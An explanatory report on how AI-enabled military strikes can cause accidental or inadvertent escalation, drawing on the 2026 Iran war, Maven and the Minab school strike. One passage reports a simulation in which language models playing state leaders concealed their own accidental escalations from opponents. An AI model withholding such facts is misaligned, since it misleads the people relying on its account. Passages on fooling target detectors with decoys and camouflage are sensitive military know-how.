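# Accidental and inadvertent escalation from AI-enabled military strikes

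## Escalation, and where AI enters a military strike

Accidental and inadvertent escalation are two ways a war can grow beyond what anyone fighting it wanted. Escalation can be accidental, as when a crew bombs the wrong building, or inadvertent, as when a commander orders an attack that seems routine to his own side but that the enemy finds intolerable. In both cases, the enemy responds with something larger. Strategists have worried about this since the Cold War, but in the 2020s armed forces have changed how they choose targets. An AI-enabled strike is one in which AI helped to find, identify, rank, approve or engage the target, whether or not a person made the final decision. The United States relied on such help in its 2026 war against Iran, and Ukraine and Israel have also used AI for targeting.

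### What counts as escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, gives a widely used definition of escalation. The Air Force requested the study after a 2004 war game in which escalation ran out of control and surprised both players and controllers. The study defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers important. New weapons or new kinds of target raise the intensity, and new territory widens the scope. Dropping twice as many bombs on the same kind of target is escalation only if at least one side thinks the nature of the war has changed.

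Escalation thresholds are matters of belief, and the two sides may not share them. Both may recognise a border or the first use of a nuclear weapon as a threshold, but other thresholds are visible to only one side. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence site for purely practical reasons. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the missiles, which NATO had not used before in that conflict, as a major escalation. Better intelligence would not always reveal such thresholds in advance. RAND argued that in many cases the relevant beliefs do not form until the event happens, and that US leaders themselves could not know beforehand how they would respond to, say, an attack on American satellites. If so, a targeting database could not include all of an enemy's thresholds, because some would not exist yet.

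Escalation comes about in three ways. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer describe them in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They credit the scheme to a 2023 Georgetown University policy brief, though Morgan and colleagues had used it in 2008.

Escalation is deliberate when the actor intends it, even if the actor does not foresee all its consequences. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of strangling the British war economy, but this brought the United States into the war far sooner than Germany had expected.

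In inadvertent escalation, one side deliberately takes an action that crosses the other side's threshold without expecting it to. In late 1950, United Nations forces drove into North Korea. Officials in Washington had considered the chance that China would intervene and dismissed it. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and then sent in its army. Historians long placed China's threshold at the Yalu river, on its own border. Chinese records have since suggested that it was the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas, far to the south. If so, UN forces had crossed it well before they approached the Yalu.

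Accidental escalation follows from an action that was mistaken or unauthorised. RAND lists typical causes that include misidentified targets and soldiers who misunderstand or ignore what their leaders want. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. The first bombing was an accident but the British and German responses were deliberate, so a single conflict can involve both kinds of escalation.

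Some writers use "inadvertent" more loosely, for any unintended escalation, including escalation caused by a malfunction. SIPRI's own paper cites two works with "inadvertent" in their titles to support a passage on causes ranging from faulty information to a broken early-warning system. The narrower senses are worth keeping because the remedies differ. A threat may deter a government from escalating on purpose, but it has no effect on a government that doesn't know it is about to escalate, and very little on a bomber crew that is lost.

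Morgan and colleagues observed that people, not weapons, escalate conflicts, and that anything that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross thresholds faster. They wrote before targeting cells used machine learning, but the observation applies well to it.

### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the military term for the process that leads from raw intelligence to a strike and back to intelligence. Countries and services divide it differently, but seven steps cover most versions. Real case files are secret, so this report illustrates the early steps with a simplified, fictional attack from *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war.

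The cycle starts with collecting data. Satellites, drones, radars, intercepted calls and social media produce far more than analysts can review. Joseph Votel, the general who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that his command often left information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. AI now screens this data first. It compares new satellite images with old ones, translates intercepted messages and flags whatever looks unusual. In the Airwars story, the algorithms flag twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. People decide where to point the sensors and which alerts to examine further.

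The next step is identification, in which an image-recognition model trained on labelled pictures matches shapes in the image to categories such as truck, launcher or radar. At the community centre, the drone's software labels some objects as large boxes or crates and labels the four people loading them, from their size and gait, as military-aged males. Neither label establishes that the boxes hold weapons. The analyst infers that from a machine-translated text message and some recent attacks in the area. If the inference is wrong, the force has a wrong target, meaning an object it strikes after mistaking it for something else.

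An identified object becomes a target when someone nominates it and assigns it a priority. *Beyond Targeting* (2026), by Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Emelia Probasco of a Georgetown University research centre, describes the American procedure for air strikes. This stage takes about a day, from 60 to 36 hours before the strike, and produces a single prioritised list. Staffs have recently done most of the work in Excel and PowerPoint, and the copies at different headquarters stop matching, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider a danger to civilians and friendly troops. Software can keep one current list for everyone and suggest an order of priority and the unit best placed to strike. Some systems also nominate targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Israel's Gospel, which uses drone footage, intercepts and surveillance data to propose buildings, tunnels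 and other structures, and a companion system, Lavender, which ranks people. Commanders set the objectives that the target rankings serve.

Staff then check each nomination against two lists. A no-strike list holds objects that the law of war or the force's own rules protect from attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies. A restricted-target list holds valid military targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. For example, a commander may want a bridge left standing until friendly troops have crossed it, rule out large bombs beside a chemical plant, or require a higher headquarters to approve any strike on a particular command post. A computer can easily compare coordinates with a list and hardly needs AI to do so. People do the difficult work, which is compiling and updating the lists and, for commanders and lawyers, deciding when a protected building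 has lost its protection because the enemy is fighting from it.

Both lists also contain only what somebody thought to enter. The staff may correctly identify a radar station without knowing that the enemy relies on it to detect a nuclear attack, or that a neighbouring state has technicians inside. The station then passes the check, and nothing in the file marks it as a strategically significant target, meaning a correctly identified object whose loss matters more to the adversary, or to a third state, than its battlefield value would suggest.

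A commander approves the strike, usually with a lawyer available to advise. Software can assemble the imagery, the target identification, an estimate of damage to the surroundings, and a recommended weapon. The commander judges whether the target is lawful, whether the military gain justifies the expected civilian harm, and whether the strike is wise. The commander considers escalation as part of that last judgment, if at all.

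Automation already does much of the clerical work in a strike. Once a person approves, the US military's Maven Smart System can send the target data and the order to fire directly to an artillery unit. Air strikes take longer because planners must match each target with a weapon, each weapon with an aircraft, and each aircraft with a crew, an escort, a tanker and radio frequencies. The US planning cycle takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. There is a quicker procedure for unexpected targets, but only a few aircraft stand by for it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that the delay frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and they expect AI to shorten it considerably. Commanders would wait less, but people would also have less time to notice a mistake.

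In the last step, damage assessment, analysts compare new imagery, pilots' reports and open sources to judge whether the target is out of action or needs another attack. Their findings help determine the next target list. Maven already supports this work, and language models could speed up the reading of reports. If analysts check only whether a building was destroyed, they will not find out if it was the wrong building.

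### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Most of the AI in this cycle is in decision-support systems, which gather intelligence and propose targets or actions to the people who decide. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s, though early versions followed decision trees that experts wrote by hand. SIPRI divides current systems into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive ones. A descriptive system organises information, for instance by plotting every vehicle in a valley. A predictive system might estimate where a convoy will be at dawn, and a prescriptive system might recommend striking it at a river crossing. One program may do all three, and even a display that recommends nothing can influence the user through what it puts at the top of the screen.

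An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The US advocacy group ARI noted in April 2026 that the Phalanx gun on warships and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems have for decades been able, under set conditions, to fire without a person triggering each shot. Their software follows fixed if-then rules, so engineers can reconstruct afterwards why a system fired. A machine-learning model instead learns its rules from training data. Its designers often cannot explain why it produced a given output, and they cannot reliably predict how it will behave in conditions the data did not cover.

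Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons differ in when a person can still stop an error that could lead to escalation. If a decision-support system makes a false identification, an analyst and a commander must review it before anyone fires, so the outcome depends on how well they check it. With an autonomous weapon, the last safeguard is the limits that operators set beforehand on place, time and type of target.

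The war in Ukraine has blurred the boundary between human-controlled and autonomous weapons. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian firms sell "last-mile" modules that guide the drone to its target without the link, even if the target moves. A person has usually made the important choices by then, and Wood and colleagues hesitate to call many of these drones properly autonomous. Further from the front, Ukrainian forces use a decision-support system, Delta, to pool and sort intelligence. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has also sent AI-enabled drones beyond the battlefield to attack Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, which are parts of Russia's nuclear forces.

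### The Maven Smart System and the 2026 Iran war

The best-documented decision-support system is the US military's Maven Smart System, developed by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video because it had more footage than its analysts could watch. The system now combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, and it helps staff find targets, choose a unit to strike them, pass on the order and assess the result. Manson reports in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* that more than 150 data sources feed it. People familiar with the operations told her that it also runs large language models, including Anthropic's Claude.

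The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, by 2022 the corps had 20 people doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. That ratio compares staff sizes nineteen years apart and doesn't show whether targeting became more or less accurate. Maven grew quickly, from 20,000 active users in 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes the 2026 figure to a Pentagon official.

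The war with Iran was its largest public test. The United States opened Operation Epic Fury on 28 February 2026, alongside an Israeli campaign, and US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners must have prepared many of those strikes well ahead, given a 72-hour air tasking cycle, so the first day shows how fast the force could work through a target list more than how fast it could write one. The following weeks are better evidence of the latter. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), announced that US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by 11 March and, in a statement carried by Israel National News, announced the 10,000th on 25 March. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total above 11,000 on 28 March, and the 6 April edition put it above 13,000. That is roughly 350 targets a day for more than five weeks, not counting Israel's.

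How much AI contributed to this is harder to establish. In the 11 March video, covered in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Cooper confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and credited them with reducing work that took hours or days to seconds. He named no systems and insisted that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said AI did the initial screening of incoming data, which left analysts free for verification and higher-level analysis. Cooper said again at the Pentagon on 16 April that people were always in the loop, according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

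Defence officials have gone further about Maven, saying they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Taken at face value, that covers essentially every target the United States hit in those four days. That claim doesn't establish how many of the targets the software proposed, how many came from older lists that Maven merely stored, or how long a person looked at each. One would want those facts before tying any particular error to AI, including the deadly strike on a school in Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) covered that strike in March.

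Nine months after the first strikes, the war was still going on. Iran was attacking US forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that militaries deploy these targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He said the systems do not address whether more strikes at a faster pace lead to victory. They are no better equipped to predict how Tehran, or anyone else, will interpret a given strike.

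## Three kinds of unintended escalation, told apart

When a strike unintentionally widens a war, someone was usually missing a fact. These strikes fall into three categories, depending on which fact was missing and who lacked it: strikes on the wrong target, strikes on a strategically significant target, and operations with limited aims that the adversary mistakes for the start of a larger attack.

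| Category | Missing fact | Who lacked it | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | What the object is | The attacker | The object's owner |
| Strategically significant target | What the object means to the adversary or to a third state | The attacker | The adversary or the third state |
| Misread limited operation | What the attacker is trying to achieve | The adversary | The attacker |

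### Twelve air-defence sites

Two hypothetical states, A and B, are already exchanging fire, and B has nuclear weapons. B's air defences have shot down several of A's reconnaissance aircraft over a disputed strait. To stop this, A's government orders a strike limited to twelve air-defence sites along the coast and to a single night. An AI system searches satellite images and intercepted radar signals and proposes the twelve sites. Staff check them against the no-strike list, a commander approves them, and every missile lands where the planners aimed it.

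In one version of the story, the system labelled eleven of the twelve sites correctly. The twelfth is a satellite-tracking station that a third country, C, runs on land it leases from B. Like B's radar sites, it has a white dome, a fence and a generator, and the model's training pictures included few such buildings that were not radar sites. C would gladly have told A what the building was. The strike kills several of C's engineers, giving C, which had stayed out of the war, a reason to join it.

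Now suppose that the system correctly labelled all twelve as B's air-defence sites, but one radar also sends its data to the centre where B watches for incoming nuclear missiles. This is a case of entanglement, the sharing of bases, sensors, missiles or communications between conventional and nuclear forces. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), the United States, China and Russia all have some equipment that serves both. Once the radar is destroyed, B can no longer see missiles coming from one direction, and its leaders can be alarmed without believing anything false. They knew what the radar did, but telling A that it was essential would also have told A which radar to destroy. *Dangerous Thresholds* describes the same difficulty. An American scholar could warn in the 1980s that a conventional war in Europe might leave Soviet nuclear forces open to a first strike, but it was unthinkable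 for Soviet leaders to say so.

Alternatively, the target list may be accurate and complete. All twelve sites are minor, none has a nuclear role, and B's other radars can cover most of the gap. A is striking them only to protect its aircraft. But B's commanders lose twelve radars within minutes and conclude that A is blinding them before attacking their missiles. James Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes this kind of misreading, in which one side regards its strikes on air defences and shared command centres as conventional operations, while the other sees them as the prelude to a disarming attack. A could explain its aims to B, but it would give the same explanation if it were planning to disarm B.

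The loss of the warning radar and the misread raid are easy to confuse because in both cases A fails to foresee B's reaction. But if B's leaders knew for certain that A planned no further attack, their alarm over the misread raid would end, while much of their alarm over the lost radar would remain, because the gap in coverage would still be there if A's leaders later changed their minds.

Better target recognition reduces only the escalation risk that comes from misidentified targets. Suppose that each nomination has a 97 per cent chance of being right and that errors are independent. The chance that at least one of the twelve is wrong is then 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31 per cent. Raising the accuracy to 99.5 per cent cuts that to about 6 per cent. It does not reduce the risk from the warning radar, which the system had already labelled correctly, or change how B interprets the raid.

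### Accidental or inadvertent

The strike on C's station leads to accidental escalation, because A meant to hit an air-defence site but hit something else. The misread raid and the strike on the warning radar both lead to inadvertent escalation, because A hit what it meant to hit but did not expect the escalation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) follows the looser usage, in which escalation from striking a misidentified target also counts as inadvertent.

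The three-part division therefore splits inadvertent escalation into two kinds, while *Dangerous Thresholds* treats it as one. Morgan and colleagues write that preventing inadvertent escalation requires enlightening the other side rather than frightening it. The split shows who needs enlightening. A has to learn what the radar does, and B has to learn, and believe, what A wants.

For accidents, they recommend reliable equipment, careful procedures and better-trained operators, reasoning that accidents usually start at the front line rather than in command centres. This is less true with AI. The mistake at C's station may go back to a contractor who labelled training pictures years earlier, and aircrew training would not have caught it. They also warn that the remedies can undermine one another. If A reassures B that it is anxious to avoid a wider war, B may be less likely to misread the raid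 but more tempted to escalate on purpose.

### Hard cases

Suppose B believes that A hit the tracking station deliberately, to frighten C out of helping B. A's denial is less believable because eleven missiles hit exactly the right buildings. In fact, A did not know what the building was, so the hit was accidental. If B retaliates, the retaliation will be deliberate but based on a false belief. *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that such a response resembles accidental escalation in some ways. It is simplest to classify each step separately. A better identification check could have prevented the hit, but now only a believable explanation can prevent the retaliation.

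The AI policy researcher Chris Meserole, cited in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), expects that if a military AI system caused an accident and the other side took it for aggression, calming the situation would be exceedingly difficult. At least one past case points the other way. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile came down in Pakistan, and India said it was an accident. *Time to Act* (2023), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes fears that Pakistan would respond in kind. Pakistan did not, though restraint was easier because the missile had killed nobody.

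Evidence from simulations is more worrying. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival states in 21 nuclear crises, 18 of which included at least one accidental escalation. The software privately notified each model of its own accidents and prompted it to consider telling the opponent. None did, and the models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. These results are weak evidence of how human leaders would behave, but better evidence of how such a model might explain a stray missile to a leader who asked about it.

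Some strikes seem to fit both the wrong-target and the strategically significant categories, but they can be sorted by asking whether the target's label was false or merely incomplete. For example, A's target file might say "air-defence radar" when the radar feeds B's nuclear warning system. If B also uses the radar for air defence, the label was incomplete and the radar is a strategically significant target. If the radar only watches for nuclear missiles, the label was false and A hit a wrong target. The same rule works for third countries. C's own station is a wrong target, but one of B's radars with C's technicians inside is a strategically significant one.

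Other strikes fall into two categories. B may lose the warning radar and also conclude that a larger attack has begun. The two errors reinforce each other, because the radar might have shown that no missiles were on their way. If A had known about the radar and left it alone, B would have kept all its warning coverage but might still have misread the other eleven strikes.

Escalation is harder to classify when the attacker was warned and went ahead. Suppose B announced before the war that it would treat an attack on its warning radars as an attack on its nuclear forces. The classification then depends on how A's leaders interpreted the warning. If they believed it and struck to raise the stakes, the escalation is deliberate. If they thought B was bluffing, it is inadvertent, as in Korea in 1950. If they thought B probably meant it, and accepted the risk without wanting the result, the case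 falls between the two. Morgan and colleagues concede that some decisions straddle this boundary. More information about the radar would not have stopped such leaders, though a more credible threat might have.

Leaders who discount a warning are sometimes right. SIPRI points out that Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 puts more emphasis on "aerospace attacks" as a condition for nuclear use and explicitly includes attacks by uncrewed aircraft. Ukraine still struck Russian strategic bomber bases in 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A declared threshold is evidence of the real one, but a state may set it low to deter attacks.

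A warning can also reach a state without reaching the people who make the decision. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, was trying to keep Britain out of the war when he ordered the army to carry out its mobilisation plan. The plan sent troops across the Belgian border to seize Liège, which would activate Britain's commitment to defend Belgium. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, only the German army could have explained this to him. Similarly, an intelligence office in A might know what the warning radar does while the database behind the AI system lists it only as an air-defence site. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the people who approved the strike knew what the radar does than whether A knew.

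### Sorting by AI failure or by political cause

Hoffman and Kim of CSET (2023), a Georgetown research centre, wrote the policy brief that SIPRI credits for its definitions. They start from ways in which AI can fail and ask what kind of escalation each might cause:

- An offensive operation that uses AI, or that interferes with the enemy's AI, can set off unforeseen failures that cascade into accidental escalation.
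- A system that is insecure, inadequately trained or applied to the wrong type of problem can feed bad information to decision-makers, who then escalate inadvertently.
- A government that discovers a compromise of its AI may doubt that its key forces will work or survive, and may escalate deliberately if war seems imminent.

This gives engineers something to work on. In the case of the tracking station, they would examine the training pictures and check whether anyone had tampered with them. It also covers the case where B finds an intruder in its air-defence software, stops trusting the software, and attacks before A has fired at anything. The three-part division leaves this case out because no strike has yet gone wrong.

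The scheme fits other parts of the scenario less well. The misidentification of the station counts as inadvertent escalation because bad information reached a commander, but it also counts as accidental because the failure occurred within an offensive operation that used AI. When B misreads a flawless raid, A's software has not failed, so the scheme would cover the case only if B had its own AI system that misjudged what was happening.

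CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) suggests two reasons why this gap matters. Properly functioning AI could speed up combat until people can no longer control escalation. An autonomous weapon could also follow its programming exactly and still do something its commander would not have wanted from a soldier in the same position. If such a weapon destroyed the warning radar because its instructions permitted attacks on air-defence radars, investigators looking for a malfunction would find none. Under the three-part division, the radar would still count as a strategically significant target, and investigators would then ask who wrote the instructions and what they knew about B's radars.

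Johnson sorts escalation by its political and psychological causes. He takes three causes of inadvertent escalation from the political scientist Barry Posen, who studied how a conventional war between nuclear powers could become nuclear, and asks how AI would affect each. The security dilemma is the tendency of one state's defensive measures to make its rivals less secure. AI worsens it by making conventional weapons better at finding nuclear forces. The fog of war is the confusion of fighting on partial information, and AI can add to it with floods of data and convincing disinformation. Offensive doctrine leads armed forces to plan early, deep attacks on enemy command systems and missiles, and AI makes such plans look more feasible.

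These causes help explain B's misreading of the raid, which the three-part division only identifies. B's leaders already had beliefs about A before the raid. Johnson argues that whether A's weapons could disarm B matters less than whether B thinks they could. He reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. An adversary that overestimates A's AI could easily mistake twelve AI-selected strikes for a disarming campaign.

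Johnson also distinguishes catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes conflict between two others, for instance by attacking one side's nuclear command systems while posing as someone else. The three-part division has no category for this. If a hacker doctored A's satellite images so that A bombed C's station, the strike would be classed like any other strike on a wrong target, and an investigator could not tell from the label that a hacker was involved.

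Johnson's causes are too broad, however, for a targeting officer to identify which check failed: the warning radar and the misread raid both count as inadvertent escalation. In much of the article, Johnson also argues from plausible mechanisms, and he calls the effect of the new disinformation techniques on a nuclear crisis "empirically untested".

He also thinks AI could lower the risk. Better detection software could prevent false alarms, and it might help China tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one. In the twelve-site scenario, B would need that software, because A already knows what it has fired. B would learn only what had hit it, and would still have to guess what A planned for the next morning. SIPRI notes that predictive systems are much better at predicting a missile's path than the intentions of the people who launched it.

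## Attacks on the wrong object

In the twelve-site scenario, A bombed C's tracking station because A's software mistook the building for a radar site. A wrong target can also result from a fake radar dome put up by an enemy, an old label that staff left in a database, or two sensors that agree because they have the same error. A language model can also produce a confident paragraph about a building that nobody has looked at for years. The best-documented case from the Iran war is the US missile strike on a school in Minab, where the known errors had little to do with image recognition.

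### How a wrong target gets onto the list

An image classifier's measured accuracy holds only for pictures like those in its training data. Snow, smoke, a lower camera angle or another country's building style can all make new pictures differ from the old ones. Many classifiers also have no "none of these" category. They compute a raw score for each category they were trained on, then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100 by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If a building scores 4 for radar site, 1 for warehouse and 1 for barracks, the percentages are about 91, 4.5 and 4.5. Scores of −6, −9 and −9 give the same percentages, because only the gaps between scores matter. The analyst sees "radar site, 91 per cent" in both cases, even though the lower scores could mean that the building resembles nothing in the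 training data.

A targeting system's confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force system was about 25 per cent accurate in real conditions while showing 90 per cent confidence, according to Military Times. An analyst who trusted the confidence figure would have expected the system to be wrong one time in ten, when it was actually wrong about three times in four.

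An enemy can exploit this weakness. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. The system did not detect them when some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one acted like a fir tree.

Hiding, as those Marines did, makes a detector miss real targets, but a decoy such as an inflatable launcher can draw a missile to an empty field, or to a yard next to something the attacker would never have chosen to hit. Camouflage can also cause false alarms later. If B hides launchers in ordinary container lorries, A's engineers will add pictures of those lorries to the training data, and the detector may then flag more lorries that carry only freight.

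Combining several sources should help identify an object, since a radar signal can contradict a photograph, but the software or its operator must first decide which signals belong to which object. A mistake there gives one object another's identity. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. According to Crootof, the ship's combat system had marked the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter, a plane half its size, and the crew fired despite contradictory data.

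Fusion can also hide the age and source of each piece of information. A map that merges this morning's drone video with a ten-year-old facility label may display both the same way. Two reports may appear to confirm each other independently when one analyst copied from the other.

Language models can make mistakes at a later stage, when someone has to sum up the evidence. Crootof notes that they invent answers and that outsiders can easily corrupt them. For example, a file might contain an old record of a naval barracks, a note that somebody has since built a wall, and an intercepted message about Saturday deliveries. A model might summarise this as naval personnel continuing to use the compound, having improved its perimeter and receiving regular supplies. The wall and the deliveries are in the file, but nothing in it shows that naval personnel still use the compound, and the summary omits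 the date of the last confirmed sighting. An analyst can check a box drawn on a photograph in a second, but checking this summary requires rereading the file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

Outdated records cause attacks on the wrong target even without AI, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. According to The Decoder, some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and at least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. Better image recognition may not catch such errors, because a building can keep the same shape after its use changes. Software that checks only whether the building is still standing will confirm the old record.

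### Why half the alarms can be false

Public figures on the accuracy of military image recognition are scarce and old. In March 2026, Military Times was still citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg had published in 2024. In those data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Like the 2021 Air Force result, these figures are too old to be a good guide to the errors of current models, but the drop in bad conditions still shows how little a single average reveals. CENTCOM's running totals of targets hit in the Iran war do not show how many were the wrong ones.

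Even with a current accuracy figure, a commander would also need to know how rare the targets are to estimate how many of the flagged objects are real targets. Suppose a province contains 10,000 objects of roughly the right size, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other objects. It flags 95 launchers and 99 other objects (1 per cent of 9,900), so about half of the objects it flags are not launchers. The table varies the example.

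| Situation | Launchers | Other objects | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole province | 100 | 9,900 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| Search limited to likely launch areas | 100 | 900 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| Whole province, most launchers destroyed | 20 | 9,900 | 19 | 99 | 84% |
| Whole province, stricter setting (finds 70%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 100 | 9,900 | 70 | 10 | 12% |

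The third row is worrying for a long campaign because, even with the same detector, false alarms make up a larger share of the objects it flags as the attacker destroys launchers. A force that still relied in the fifth week on results measured in the first would be badly overconfident. The stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses 30 launchers, which a commander who expects a launch tonight may not accept.

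How much a second sensor helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose it has the same error rates and A strikes only what both sensors flag. If their errors are independent, both will flag a given harmless object only once in 10,000 times, so the pair flags about 90 launchers and one harmless object. But if both sensors react to any long vehicle under a tarpaulin, most of the 99 false alarms will remain. The same applies to human review. If analysts reject nine in ten of the 99 false alarms and no real launchers, the share of wrong targets falls to about one in ten. They will catch far fewer false alarms if they consult the same faulty record as the software.

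When forces carry out many strikes, even a small error rate regularly produces wrong targets. At 1,000 strikes a day, a 1 per cent error rate means ten wrong targets a day. (This is 1 per cent of strikes, whereas the detector's 1 per cent was a share of harmless objects.) US forces had hit about 13,000 targets in Iran by 6 April. A 1 per cent error rate would have meant about 130 wrong ones, though the true rate is unknown.

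Most strikes on the wrong target would not widen a war. Suppose that one in 200 wrong targets belongs to a third country. A force making 20 strikes a day with a 1 per cent error rate would hit a third country's target about once in 1,000 days. At 1,000 strikes a day with the same error rate, it would do so every 20 days.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account. Its anonymous sources, officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, described two Tomahawk cruise missiles hitting the building and its grounds. The Associated Press (2026), which reconstructed the attack from video, open sources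 and interviews, put the number at one or more.

Reported death tolls range from 156 to more than 175. In March, Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, gave a toll of at least 165. In May, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) cited Iranian officials who put it at more than 175 children and teachers. Iranian state media reported 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. These two counts look the most reliable because they are close to each other and break down the dead. According to Bloomberg, no other American targeting error this century has killed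 as many children.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images indicate that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. UN investigators found no evidence of military use of the school itself. Both may be right, since the base could have been active while the school had no military use.

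US records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, The Decoder reported, but nobody updated the entry. *The New York Times* found that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because seven-year-old imagery would date from about 2019, after the walls and the pitch had appeared. The imagery may have been older or of poorer quality than reported, or someone may have seen the pitch without realizing what it implied.

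Senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If the report is correct, ignorance was only part of the problem, because the commanders had been warned.

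Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut another safeguard, the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Their review was optional but had become routine, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg were unsure whether it would have caught the mistake. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre had also scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work.

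A preliminary US review had found the United States at fault for the Iran school strike by early March, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. Egypt Independent reported that investigators submitted their work in April. In October, The Straits Times reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest, while a Pentagon official maintained that the investigation was still going on.

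In September, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from a strike on the base. According to passages quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), it also found that they were reckless about whether the building was civilian, a failure it called "beyond mere negligence". Some coverage shortened this to a claim that the United States had intentionally bombed a school. But the mission's findings are compatible with a wrong target, since an attacker can aim carefully at a building and be mistaken about what it is. The US State Department rejected the report.

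Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, US forces relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead said that the facility's classification had not been corrected. If there was also a report of a commander, planners had a second claim to check, and correcting the old record alone might not have saved the school.

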